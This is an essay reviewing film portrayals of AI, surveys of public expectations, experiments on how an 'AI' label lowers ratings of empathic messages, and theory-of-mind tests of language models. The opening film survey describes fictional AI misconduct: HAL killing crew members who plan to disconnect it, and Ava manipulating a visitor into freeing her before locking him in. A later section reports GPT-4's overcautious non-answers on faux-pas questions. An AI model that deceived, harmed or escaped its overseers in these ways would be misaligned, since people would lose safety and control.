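HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is probably the best-known cold machine in film. It speaks in the same soft voice whatever happens, and it kills most of the crew. But it understands people well. It compliments an astronaut's sketches while sounding him out about his doubts over the mission. When two astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, it reads their lips through the window. Later it tells Dave Bowman, the last survivor, that it can see he is upset, and suggests he take a stress pill. HAL is right about his mood, but the suggestion is grotesque because HAL has just murdered his colleagues.

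The killer robot in *The Terminator* (1984) has much cruder manners. When a man outside its hotel room asks about the smell, it picks an obscene reply from a list on its internal display. Yet it imitates the voice of Sarah Connor's mother on the phone well enough that Sarah tells it how to reach her. In the 1991 sequel, a reprogrammed machine of the same type protects Sarah's son, who has to teach it slang. Near the end, it says it now knows why people cry but could never cry itself.

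Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), comes closest to the socially inept machine. He has an enormous memory and, for most of the story, no emotions. He takes idioms literally and ruins jokes. In one episode he tries having a girlfriend, and when she kisses him and asks what he was thinking about, he lists several things, including the maximum pressure he could safely apply to her lips. Data often misreads people, but he is loyal, patient and considerate, and his crewmates are fond of him. HAL treats people terribly despite reading them accurately.

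Other famous machines are emotional. C-3PO, the golden robot in *Star Wars* (1977), specializes in etiquette and translation and spends much of his time panicking. He knows the customs of countless peoples, but he can't tell when he is intruding. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, he interrupts a kiss to report that he has found a fault in the ship.

Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), is as good with people as any human character in the film. She hears hesitation in her user's voice, teases him, and comforts him over his divorce. They fall in love, and he later finds out that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), can tell from a visitor's face when he is lying. She gets him to fall for her and help her escape from the house where her maker keeps her, and then leaves him locked inside.

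Fiction includes both socially inept machines, such as Data in *Star Trek*, and socially skilled ones, such as Ava in *Ex Machina*, so individual examples can't show which portrayal is typical. Finding out requires choosing a set of films by a fixed rule and counting how many portray machines each way.

### Counting robots in films

The study most often cited on this question is *Fictional robots as a data source in HRI research* (Kriz, Ferro and colleagues, 2010), where HRI means human–robot interaction. The researchers first recorded which human abilities robots displayed in 12 American films. The robots reliably showed cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and remembering, but didn't reliably show social ones. The researchers then surveyed students about what they expected of real robots, and found the same pattern.

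This finding is easy to overstate. If robots don't reliably show social abilities, most of them may lack those abilities, or some may have them while others don't. A set of films containing HAL, C-3PO and a Terminator would produce the second result. The sample is also small, with each of the twelve films counting for about 8 per cent, and the study came out before *Her* and *Ex Machina*.

*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) reports contrary evidence from a much larger sample of 134 films and series, which contained 108 different robots. Of the 74 robots with humanoid bodies, 68 could interact with people at an almost human level. Almost all the titles were in English, and they were mostly recent, with a third from the last five years and fewer than 6 per cent from before 1980.

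The two results may not conflict, because the researchers counted different things. A robot can interact at an almost human level, in that it converses fluently, and still be hopeless at jokes and courtship. The android Data, who is on Saffari and colleagues' list, talks perfectly well. The researchers also did the tagging themselves, and "almost human" leaves a lot of room for judgement.

Robots in films often speak fluently, partly because plots need them to. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, says in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* that an AI in a story has to be able to communicate with the other characters. Even a screenwriter who thinks real machines will never manage a conversation has to write a robot that can, or give it very little to do. Talkative robots in films are therefore weak evidence of what writers or audiences expect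 from real machines.

Saffari and colleagues also found that 49 of 59 robots in servant or assistant roles stayed loyal to their owners, so the famous murderous servant is an exception in this sample.

The third count covers fewer films but looks at social ability more directly. *Robots in movies* (Oliveira and Yadollahi, 2024) analysed 34 films and franchises and found that the robots tended either to have extraordinary social abilities or to be violent and destructive, with the first type slightly more common. Relationships between humans and robots were accordingly either friendships or feuds. However, the researchers chose films with social robots, so a robot arm that never speaks could not have been included. They also treat social skill and violence as opposites, but Ava fits both types because her social skill makes her dangerous.

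In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter*, a report based on workshops with researchers from Cambridge and elsewhere. The participants complained that popular stories in the English-speaking West swing between utopia and catastrophe and usually give AI a human-looking body. They worried that this would inflate both hopes and fears and distract people from real systems, most of which have no body. The report records expert opinion and doesn't measure the stories' effects. But the following year Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published a survey of 1,078 British adults, which found that a quarter thought AI meant robots.

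On the whole, these counts don't support the claim that fiction mostly shows socially inept machines. They fit better with the view that film robots nearly always think and talk well but vary in social skill, from Data to Samantha.

### What people expect

The public's expectations are less varied. Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, cite an earlier survey of more than 2,000 people, most of whom expected robots to be precise, reliable and rational, but not alive or able to feel. In another study, people who imagined a household robot mentioned traits such as efficiency more often than compassion. But Horstmann and Krämer point out that such surveys tend not to separate what people expect from what they would like. Someone who says that robots should have no feelings may be predicting this or wishing for it.

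They therefore interviewed 13 students in Germany, asking first what they expected of social robots and then separately what they would prefer. Twelve expected help with housework and cooking. The students distinguished between imitating or recognising emotions and having them, which many surveys fail to do. Eight expected robots to imitate human emotions, and seven expected robots to recognise people's emotions and react to them. But ten said that robots wouldn't have emotions of their own, and eight said that robots wouldn't be able to feel empathy. Six would have liked an empathetic robot. The students mentioned mathematical skill only when describing what they expected, and empathy as an ability of robots only when describing what they wanted.

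About half of the students thought that a robot would notice when somebody was sad, and most doubted that it would feel anything in response. But one student described the missing empathy as the ability "to really know, whether another person is feeling bad", which sounds more like a doubt about understanding than about feeling. Thirteen students are too few to establish how common each view is, but their answers show that "robots can't do empathy" has at least two meanings.

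Horstmann and Krämer then surveyed 433 people online, asking how strongly they agreed that robots have each of 30 skills, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The answers fell into two groups, with machine-like skills averaging 3.56 and human-like skills only 1.56. But the human-like average included items such as "Robots are able to feel pain," which a person could reject while still thinking a robot might make a good negotiator.

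Most of these people had never met a social robot. Banks (2020), in *Optimus Primed*, avoided this problem by showing 410 American adults a video of a real one, a humanoid called Ray that describes its abilities and asks viewers whether they think it is real. The viewers then rated Ray's abilities on seven-point scales. The table rescales both surveys' results so that 0 is the lowest possible average and 100 the highest.

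| What people rated | Average, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Robots' machine-like skills (Horstmann and Krämer) | 64 |
| Robots' human-like skills (Horstmann and Krämer) | 14 |
| Ray's ability to deal with reality (Banks) | 67 |
| Ray's social and moral capacity (Banks) | 34 |
| Ray's capacity for feeling (Banks) | 24 |

The two surveys sampled different countries and age groups and asked different questions, so small differences between their results aren't meaningful. Both found a large gap between thinking and feeling. Banks's respondents placed social and moral capacity between the two, closer to feeling. Ray also appears in the video as a charming host reciting a script, which gives viewers little reason to credit it with anything more.

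Both surveys draw on research on mind perception, which studies what kinds of mind people attribute to others. Its founding study is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. About two thousand people compared pairs of characters online on 18 mental capacities, deciding, for example, whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more able to feel pain. The 13 characters also included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot with a movable face.

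The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation. They called these "experience", which covers capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and joy, and "agency", which covers self-control, planning, memory and thought. Adult humans scored high on both, while babies scored high only on experience. People rated the robot as having some agency and almost no experience.

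The robot's low score for experience leaves open what respondents thought of its social understanding, though people often cite this result as evidence that the public thinks machines are emotionally blind. In the survey, recognising emotions grouped with agency, alongside planning and memory. The characters that respondents thought good at planning were usually the ones they thought good at reading feelings, whether or not they thought those characters felt much themselves. God is the extreme case, scoring highest for agency and very low for experience.

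The surveys show clearly that people don't expect machines to feel. It is much less clear whether people expect machines to misread others, because few of the surveys include a separate question about this. Someone who says that AI can't understand emotions may be predicting how a chatbot will perform, for example that it will miss the sadness in a message, or may mean only that it can't feel anything in response.

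### Did films cause the expectation?

Kriz and colleagues found the same pattern in film robots and in students' expectations. The students may have learned these expectations from the films, but the match could also have arisen in several other ways.

The films and the students may both have been responding to real machines. By 2010 people were used to calculators, ticket machines and automated phone menus, which handled arithmetic or record-keeping very well but did not respond to tone. Somebody who had never seen a science fiction film could have formed the same expectation from using them. Audiences' expectations could also have shaped the films, since screenwriters grow up with the same ideas about machines as everybody else and want viewers to find their robots believable. The students had also presumably seen different films. To show that films affect expectations, researchers need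 to compare people who have seen more or fewer of them, or different ones.

Horstmann and Krämer combined people's contact with real robots, their exposure to reports about real robots and the number of fictional robots they remembered into a single measure of experience. The number of fictional robots contributed most to this measure. People one standard deviation higher on it rated robots' skills about a third of a standard deviation higher. But machine-like skills dominated the measure of skill, so the result mainly shows that people who know more robots think robots are more capable. It doesn't show whether people who remember warm robots expect robots to be warm.

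Horstmann and Krämer did separate the characters by type when they looked at fears. The more villains people remembered, such as HAL and the Terminator, the more they expected robots to turn on humans. The link was real but small, since all the media and contact measures together explained about 5 per cent of the differences between people. Participants had also gone through a list of 16 films and series before answering the questions about expectations, which may have reminded them of killer robots. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that a survey taken at one point in time can't show what caused what.

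Other studies found that people who watch robot films are friendlier towards robots. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. Those who had seen more had fewer negative attitudes towards robots (a correlation of −.28). *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E* were each weakly linked to warmer attitudes, while no film with a menacing robot was measurably linked to attitudes either way.

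Self-selection could easily explain this. Nearly half of the sample came from an immersive screening of *Blade Runner* in London, where the researchers were exhibiting their own robot. People who dress up for a science fiction film probably liked robots already, as Riek and colleagues more or less concede.

Older adults show a similar pattern. Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots* reports that those who recalled more film robots were less anxious about using a real one. The sample was 379 people aged 60 to 86, of whom 160 could name only one robot film (Green, *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds*). Memory further complicates this result, because an 80-year-old who can list three films may differ from one who can list only one in ways unrelated to cinema.

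In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his care robot, or a film about a supposed time traveller. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what care robots are for, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was just as large two weeks later. They were no more willing overall to use such a robot, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. So one film can change how people picture a machine, but the researchers asked about chores and care, not about whether a robot would understand the person it was looking after.

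Fiction may influence people's ideas about robots less than researchers tend to assume. Banks asked her respondents to explain what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. Most described a programmed machine that performs tasks, and these ideas had no detectable link with how many fictional robots they could recall. However, that test seems to have included only about 49 of the 410 respondents, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. In the full sample, people's opinions of fictional robots did have a modest link with their judgements of Ray.

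For a doctoral thesis, Wasielewska collected 29,365 comments about 16 real social robots and found 632 references to science fiction, or roughly one for every 46 comments. In Horstmann and Krämer's interviews, by contrast, nine of the 13 students brought up robot films. The setting probably explains part of the difference, since a student who has to talk about future robots for half an hour will use whatever examples come to mind. People can also absorb an idea from a film without mentioning it.

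Films also may not raise people's expectations of robots as much as roboticists usually complain they do. *Human robot interaction and fiction* (Sandoval, Mubin and Obaid, 2014) describes a mismatch between what film robots do and what real ones can do. Saffari and colleagues predict that audiences who have watched so many sociable humanoids now expect fully human-like interaction from real robots, though they say that questionnaires would have to confirm it. Horstmann and Krämer's respondents remembered nine fictional robots on average, from a list that included Wall-E, C-3PO and Ava, but still rated robots' human-like skills near the bottom of the scale. That rating should have been higher if people simply copied their expectations from films, so they seem able to enjoy Wall-E without concluding that a real robot would have his feelings.

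### Has using chatbots changed the picture?

All these surveys of expected skills predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and they concern robots with bodies. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have used a chatbot whose replies include apologies, jokes and questions about the user's life. This has probably changed what people expect of machines, at least somewhat.

In *Science fiction hasn't prepared us to imagine machine learning*, Underwood (2021), who teaches English and information science at the University of Illinois, argued that science fiction's old characters were the wrong guide to AI. He complained that news stories invite readers to picture AI as either a helpful servant or an inscrutable enemy like HAL. He thought a language model was closer to the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of endless books, because the model extrapolates from human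 culture and has no aims of its own. His point about aims is much weaker now that developers sell assistants that pursue a task for hours.

In a survey of 300 American adults published in 2024, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that about two-thirds thought ChatGPT might have at least some degree of conscious experience. Those who used it more often attributed more experience to it. This contrasts sharply with Kismet's near-zero score in 2007, although the questions were different and granting a small chance of experience concedes little. Frequent use may have changed people's minds, or people who find chatbots lifelike may use them more.

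A warmer view of machines doesn't necessarily bring more optimism about their effects. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the polling organisation Pew Research Center reported that half of American adults thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while only 5 per cent thought it would make them better. The question was about human relationships, so the answers don't show whether respondents believed machines were bad with people. A pessimistic respondent might think chatbots are poor company, or might fear they are such good company that people will stop bothering with each other, which is roughly the plot of *Her*.

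Films now tell stories about lovable software, which makes it harder to say that experience has replaced fiction as the source of people's expectations. Singler told TechRadar that people unsurprisingly feel they are meeting the artificial beings of science fiction, because developers designed some chatbot personas with those stories in mind and trained the models on them. If she is right, a user who finds a chatbot warm and attentive may partly be recognising a character like Samantha in *Her*. L. R. Lam, a novelist interviewed for the same article, worries that stories about conscious machines lead people to trust chatbots too readily, which is the opposite of the complaint that fiction makes people think machines are cold.

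People may also have two pictures of AI, one of "robots" or "AI" in general and another of the assistant on their phone. A woman who thinks machines can't understand feelings may still ask a chatbot how to word a message to her grieving brother, and find the answer tactful. If a pollster then asked her about AI and emotion, her answer could depend on whether the question made her think of the Terminator or of that message. To find out whether chatbots have changed expectations, pollsters would have to ask the same questions about a named chatbot over several years, and ask separately whether it notices feelings, responds well to them and has any.

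## What the expectation of a cold machine does to people's judgement

Surveys show that people expect machines to think well and feel little or nothing. That expectation may change how they take a kind message they believe a machine wrote. Researchers test this by showing people the same message and changing only who they say wrote it. Most of these experiments find that people like a supportive message somewhat less when they think it came from an AI. The reason is harder to establish, because readers might be underrating the machine or might care who is writing to them.

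### The same message under two labels

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. Participants described a difficult situation in their own lives, such as losing a job or nursing an injured partner, and either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote each of them a reply. The researchers told some recipients that a human had written the reply and others that Bing Chat had, whichever had actually written it. The 456 people who completed the study rated how heard the reply made them feel on a seven-point scale.

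Ratings of feeling heard averaged 5.81 for replies labelled as human and 5.13 for replies labelled as AI, according to cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that reruns the study's public data. The gap is about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.49), so a random person from the human-label group would have felt more heard than a random person from the AI-label group about 64 per cent of the time.

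Bing Chat's replies also scored higher than the humans', averaging 5.74 against 5.17 across both labels. The label made about the same difference whoever had written the reply, so we can estimate the score for each combination of author and label by adding the two effects.

| Who really wrote the reply | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | about 6.1 | about 5.4 |
| Another participant | about 5.5 | about 4.8 |

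When Bing Chat's responses were labelled as human, they scored more than half a point higher than responses people had written. When the labels were accurate, the two scored about the same, as Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) also point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. But the human writers were strangers recruited online, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a friend or a counsellor.

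*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants in total, in which an AI wrote every reply. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote a reply, and rated how empathic it was. Those who believed a human had written it gave higher ratings (*d* = 0.34). The same pattern appeared with other language models and with replies of different lengths.

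A smaller replication with a newer model gave a similar result. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a class project at Stanford, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, analysed data from 272 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.47. The average empathy rating was about 9.2 out of 10 under the human label and 8.5 under the AI label, so people still found replies very empathic when they thought a machine had written them.

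The label seems to matter less to people judging advice meant for somebody else. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate relationship advice, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by humans. In the first experiment, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored higher for overall quality (4.02 against 3.58 out of 5), and the label had no statistically significant effect. It may still have had a small one, since all eight averages were slightly lower under the AI label than under the human one. The researchers excluded nearly a third of the original participants because they couldn't remember what they had been told about the author, and the label may not have made much impression on the rest either.

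In a second experiment, with 500 people, every page repeated the label. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality (*d* = 0.26) and emotional empathy (*d* = 0.21), but the advice GPT-4 had actually written still scored higher for quality. The onlookers in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study likewise rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, regardless of the label.

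### Which tasks people trust to a machine

Psychologists were studying algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when a program does as well or better, well before ChatGPT. In 2019 the marketing researchers Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than with tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data. Trust rose when the researchers described a subjective task as one that benefits from measurement.

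The same year, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge reported a similar reluctance in medicine. When they offered students a free stress assessment, about 40 per cent signed up if a doctor would do it and 26 per cent if a computer would. Longoni and her colleagues traced the reluctance to a fear that a machine would treat patients as average cases and miss what was unusual about them. This fear resembles the worry that language models know only the typical person.

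More recent work on medical advice finds a similar but smaller effect. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis and colleagues (2024) showed 1,050 people the same advice and told each of them that it came from a human, an AI, or both together. People who thought an AI had written it found it less empathic (*d* = 0.27) and less reliable (*d* = 0.28) than people who thought a human had, but no harder to understand. Advice attributed to a human and an AI together was rated no better than advice attributed to an AI alone.

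People's stated preferences can also differ from what they like. Festor and colleagues describe a study by Osborne and Bailey in which people said beforehand that they would prefer human advice on subjects such as relationships. They then rated ChatGPT's advice above human advice even on those subjects, although the preference weakened when they learned that ChatGPT had written it.

Many people now choose to discuss personal matters with a machine anyway. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked nearly 1,900 people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI chatbot or with another participant. In each of three studies, between 63 and 76 per cent chose the AI. On average, participants expected humans to be more supportive (*d* = 0.43) but also much more judgemental (*d* = 0.71), and both beliefs predicted which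 partner they chose.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) found the opposite preference in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Their participants chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time, according to *The AI empathy paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website. Shi and colleagues suggest that the format explains the difference. Wenger's participants received a single reply, whereas Shi's expected a live conversation with a stranger, which gives people more reason to fear being judged. If that's right, people can think machines are cold and still prefer to confide in one.

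### How the belief changes the conversation

A person who thinks they are talking to a limited machine may also talk differently, and so see less of what it can do. In 2011 Holly Branigan and colleagues studied this with a picture-naming game. Many objects have two acceptable names, one of them less common. Participants were more likely to adopt their partner's uncommon name if they believed the partner was a computer rather than a person, and more likely still if the computer seemed basic rather than advanced. The partner's lines always came from a script. Presumably people thought that a simple program might not recognize any other word.

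Sticking to words the machine has already used is sensible, but people who do so never find out whether it would have understood others. Someone who expects a chatbot to be stupid and types "refund broken kettle" gives it no chance to detect that they are upset.

People may also put less effort into the conversation. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students exchange answers to eight personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was. The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance, either from real students or from PaLM 2, an older Google model playing fictional students. When everyone believed their partner was human, students paired with the AI felt closer to their partner (4.48 on a nine-point scale) than those paired with a human (3.85).

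The researchers then compared 334 people whose partners had been labelled as either human or AI. Closeness averaged 4.17 for those who thought they were talking to a human and 3.72 for those who thought it was an AI. The second group also wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words instead of 198, though they revealed about as much about themselves. People who wrote more also tended to feel closer to their partner, but this doesn't show which caused which. The AI label also made the partner's answers less believable. A reader who knows that the "25-year-old student" describing a treasured memory is a chatbot has good reason to think the memory is made up.

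The partner's answers were fixed, so the shorter messages couldn't affect them. In a live chat, shorter messages might affect the replies, since a model with less information has to guess more. Shi and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They randomly assigned people to a five-minute conversation with an AI or a human, so some who had asked for a human got an AI. A language model rated the AI's replies in the transcripts as equally empathic whether or not people had wanted an AI, but those who had wanted one reported a better conversation. The difference therefore seems to lie mostly in how people experienced the replies, though the conversations were short and a model scoring another model's empathy may miss things a human reader would notice.

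### When a machine seems to have feelings

Machines that seem to have feelings often unnerve people, so coldness isn't all that people dislike about machines. In 2012 Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, two of the psychologists behind the survey on mind perception, described a supercomputer to people in different ways. The version that could feel unnerved them more than the version that could plan and act. People were also unnerved by a man described as unable to feel anything. They seem to be disturbed by a mismatch with their expectations that humans have feelings and machines don't.

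This could also explain the label effect. "My heart aches for you" is a conventional, kind thing for a friend to write, but readers who believe a chatbot wrote it may find it creepy or dishonest, because the machine seems to claim feelings they think it doesn't have. Rubin and colleagues found that the label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. People might mark a plainer reply down less when they learn that an AI wrote it.

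But unease isn't inevitable. Castelo and his colleagues found that people became more willing to use algorithms for subjective tasks after reading that algorithms can do things like recognise emotions. Most chatbot users presumably want a machine that recognises their emotions, whether or not it has emotions itself. Stories can also reduce unease. In a 2015 field experiment, Martina Mara and Markus Appel had 75 people meet Telenoid, a pale, limbless robot with a humanlike face. People who first read a short story about the robot found it less eerie than those who read a factual leaflet or nothing. As with *Robot and Frank*, the story may have worked by making a strange machine easier to understand.

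### Underrating the machine, or wanting someone who cares

Suppose a widow receives two letters of condolence with exactly the same wording, one from a neighbour and one from her bank's software. If she finds the bank's letter wooden and the neighbour's touching, knowing who sent them has distorted her reading. But she might think both are equally well written and reasonably value only the neighbour's, because it shows that somebody thought about her. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as unable to feel, care or be invested in a relationship, and that these capacities make support effective.

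Comparing which ratings fall helps separate the two explanations. In Yin and colleagues' data, the AI label lowered people's sense of connection to the responder by 0.93 points and their sense of being heard by 0.68, but their rating of how accurately the reply captured what they had said by only 0.32. If people want care from someone who can care, we would expect the large drop in connection. The smaller drop in rated accuracy is harder to defend, because a summary of somebody's problem is equally accurate whoever wrote it. Participants also felt 0.70 points less understood when they thought the reply came from an AI, but this could mean they thought it had missed the point or that nobody was there to understand them.

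Zhao's replication found a similar pattern. The AI label clearly lowered ratings of how much the responder shared the person's feelings and cared about them, but the drop for understanding was smaller and could have been due to chance. Festor and colleagues asked raters whether the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations". Someone who believes machines have no emotions should give an AI a lower score on that, so this part of the label effect needn't involve misjudging the text.

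In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), most users of AI chatbots saw feeling with someone and caring about them as the main difference between human and AI empathy. Nearly all called the chatbot's empathy a simulation, but they didn't dismiss all of it. One said that "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" it is real, and that this is comforting.

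Care can't be the whole explanation, because AI labels also lower ratings for material that doesn't call for it. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested news headlines on 4,976 people in Britain and America. The label made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or written by humans. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to readers assuming that an AI produced the headlines without human involvement. The drop in the perceived reliability of medical advice in Reis and colleagues' study looks similar. In these cases, doubt about AI made people mark down good material along with bad, though doubting unfamiliar AI advice may be a sensible precaution.

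People's views also change quickly with experience, which suggests that many underrate the machine at first. After five minutes with an AI, Shi and colleagues' participants thought it considerably more supportive than they had expected (*d* = 0.91). Those who had asked for a human now rated the AI about as highly as those who had chosen it did beforehand. People who had asked for a human and got one were disappointed. Even so, only people who had chosen the AI rated AI support clearly above human support.

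People's choices are the best evidence that they want something beyond good wording. Wenger and colleagues' participants preferred humans overall, even though they rated the AI's replies higher when they chose the AI. Those ratings probably make the AI look better than it was, because they came only from occasions when people had picked it. Festor and colleagues also report that participants in Rubin's research would wait significantly longer for a human reply when they could have had an AI one at once. Waiting makes sense if they expected the human to write a better reply, or if they wanted a person to read what they had written.

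The humans in these experiments were mostly paid strangers or research assistants, so they offered little care. If people value care from someone who can give it, the label should matter much more when the supposed author is a sister or an old friend. If they are only underrating the machine, it shouldn't matter much who the human is, unless they also expect a friend to write better. None of these experiments varied the relationship, so they can't show how much more people would mind learning that a machine wrote a message from someone they love.

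## Tests of whether models can track what others believe

People judge a message differently when they learn that a machine wrote it, so their impressions are a poor guide to how well the machine understands anybody. Tests with right and wrong answers avoid that problem. Many of the tests researchers have given language models are about belief, and many of those are variations on the story about Sally's marble. Since 2023, researchers have often designed a new test to rule out some shortcut for passing the last one. Strong models now pass nearly all the classic versions but still make odd mistakes on newer ones, although some of those mistakes may come from flaws in the tests.

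### The first passes, and the changes that broke them

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, made the best-known early claim that language models could pass false-belief tests. He gave 11 models 40 tasks, some resembling the Sally and Anne story and others involving mislabeled containers. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside. The task is to predict what she thinks is in it.

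A model could answer "chocolate" just by repeating the label. To rule this out, Kosinski wrote eight versions of every task: the false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character knows the truth, and a reversed copy of each. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. Guessing between two answers would give it at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing so. The oldest models solved no tasks. Two OpenAI models from November 2022 and March 2023 each solved 20 per cent, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds did in earlier studies.

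Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, thought the models might still be matching familiar stories. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he took a version of the popcorn story that GPT-3.5 had passed and changed one detail at a time. He made the bag clear plastic, said that Sam couldn't read, had a trusted friend tell her what was in the bag, or had her fill the bag and write the false label herself. In all four cases Sam has no reason to expect chocolate, but GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of between 87 and 98 per cent.

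GPT-4 had the same weakness. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) tested the clear container more systematically and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8 per cent of the time. Guessing between popcorn and chocolate would have been right about half the time, so the models were biased towards the answer on the label.

But a model can fail this question without being bad at tracking beliefs, because it might not infer that people can see through clear plastic. Pi and colleagues tested this by adding the missing step to the story, and some of the failures went away. A later review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), likewise traces many of these errors to models' limited grasp of the physical world, which they learn about only through language.

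Newer models do much better on such changes, with two exceptions. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. They wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, in case the models had read his during training. All four models passed the ordinary Sally and Anne task and got most of the altered label stories right. With its reasoning switched on, Claude got all of the altered ones right.

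The exceptions were stories about a moved object that remains in plain view. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is out, and Adu then comes home and enters the room. The intended answer is that he will look on the suitcase, since he can see the flower there, but every model answered "chest". Claude's reasoning summary for this story includes the line "This is a classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is trivial only for someone who pictures the room. They may be right, but the line could also come from a model that matched the story to a well-known test and gave that test's usual answer.

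Other evidence suggests that some models expect false beliefs where there are none. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores on a reworded set of Sally and Anne stories, about half of which involve no mistaken belief. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, got every false-belief question right, so it would have looked perfect on a test without true beliefs. But it got only 36 per cent of the true-belief questions right. GPT-4o had the opposite bias, answering 38.5 per cent of the false-belief questions and 80.5 per cent of the true-belief ones correctly.

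### Comparisons with adults

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people on a range of tests. According to IEEE Spectrum, GPT-4 matched the people on false beliefs and beat them on irony, hints and a set of puzzling short stories. It did worse only at recognising a faux pas, in which somebody says something hurtful without realising it. Llama 2 did better than people on the faux pas test but worse on irony, hints and the stories.

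GPT-4's low score and Llama 2's high score on the faux pas test were both misleading. A story might have a dinner guest call the soup bland, unaware that the man beside her made it. One of the test questions is whether she knew. GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't include this information. When the researchers asked whether she more likely knew or didn't know, it answered correctly, so they attributed its low score to excessive caution. Llama 2's high score seems to have come from a tendency to say that the speaker didn't know, which is the correct answer whenever there is a faux pas.

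In the Strange Stories test, the reader has to explain why characters in short stories lie, joke, pretend or bluff. The newer models that De Haan and colleagues tested made almost no mistakes, and GPT-5 made none. Claude and Grok 3 mini both misread a story about a boy who is cleaning the kitchen when a bag of flour bursts. His father walks in and says that everything is so clean now. Both models considered sarcasm but answered that the father had probably not noticed the flour yet.

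In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by varying the number of useful cues in a story and adding irrelevant details. Of the five models they tested, the earlier and smaller ones depended heavily on the number of cues. GPT-4o did about as well as the human comparison group, even in the hardest conditions. Simple cue-matching is therefore a less likely explanation for its success, because the researchers had varied the cues.

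Models have also done well with long chains of beliefs. In 2024 Winnie Street and colleagues tested five models and a group of adults on questions up to the sixth order, such as "Does Ann think that Bob hopes that Cara knows what Dev wants Ed to believe about Flo's plans?" GPT-4 reached adult level overall and beat the adults at the sixth order. Few social situations require such long chains, which also strain people's memory, so the result may reflect an ability to keep track of clauses more than an understanding of people. De Haan and colleagues' models were also nearly perfect on questions up to the fifth level. The models' errors about characters' mental states were all on the same few questions, which may just have been unusually hard.

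### Conversations and wider tests

People rarely say who believes what, so when someone joins or leaves a conversation, the others have to remember which parts that person heard. In late 2023, Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues built a test of this called FANToM. In a typical conversation, someone leaves, the others discuss a topic, and the person comes back. The model has to say what the person who left believes about that topic, then list who could answer a question about it and who has access to a particular piece of information.

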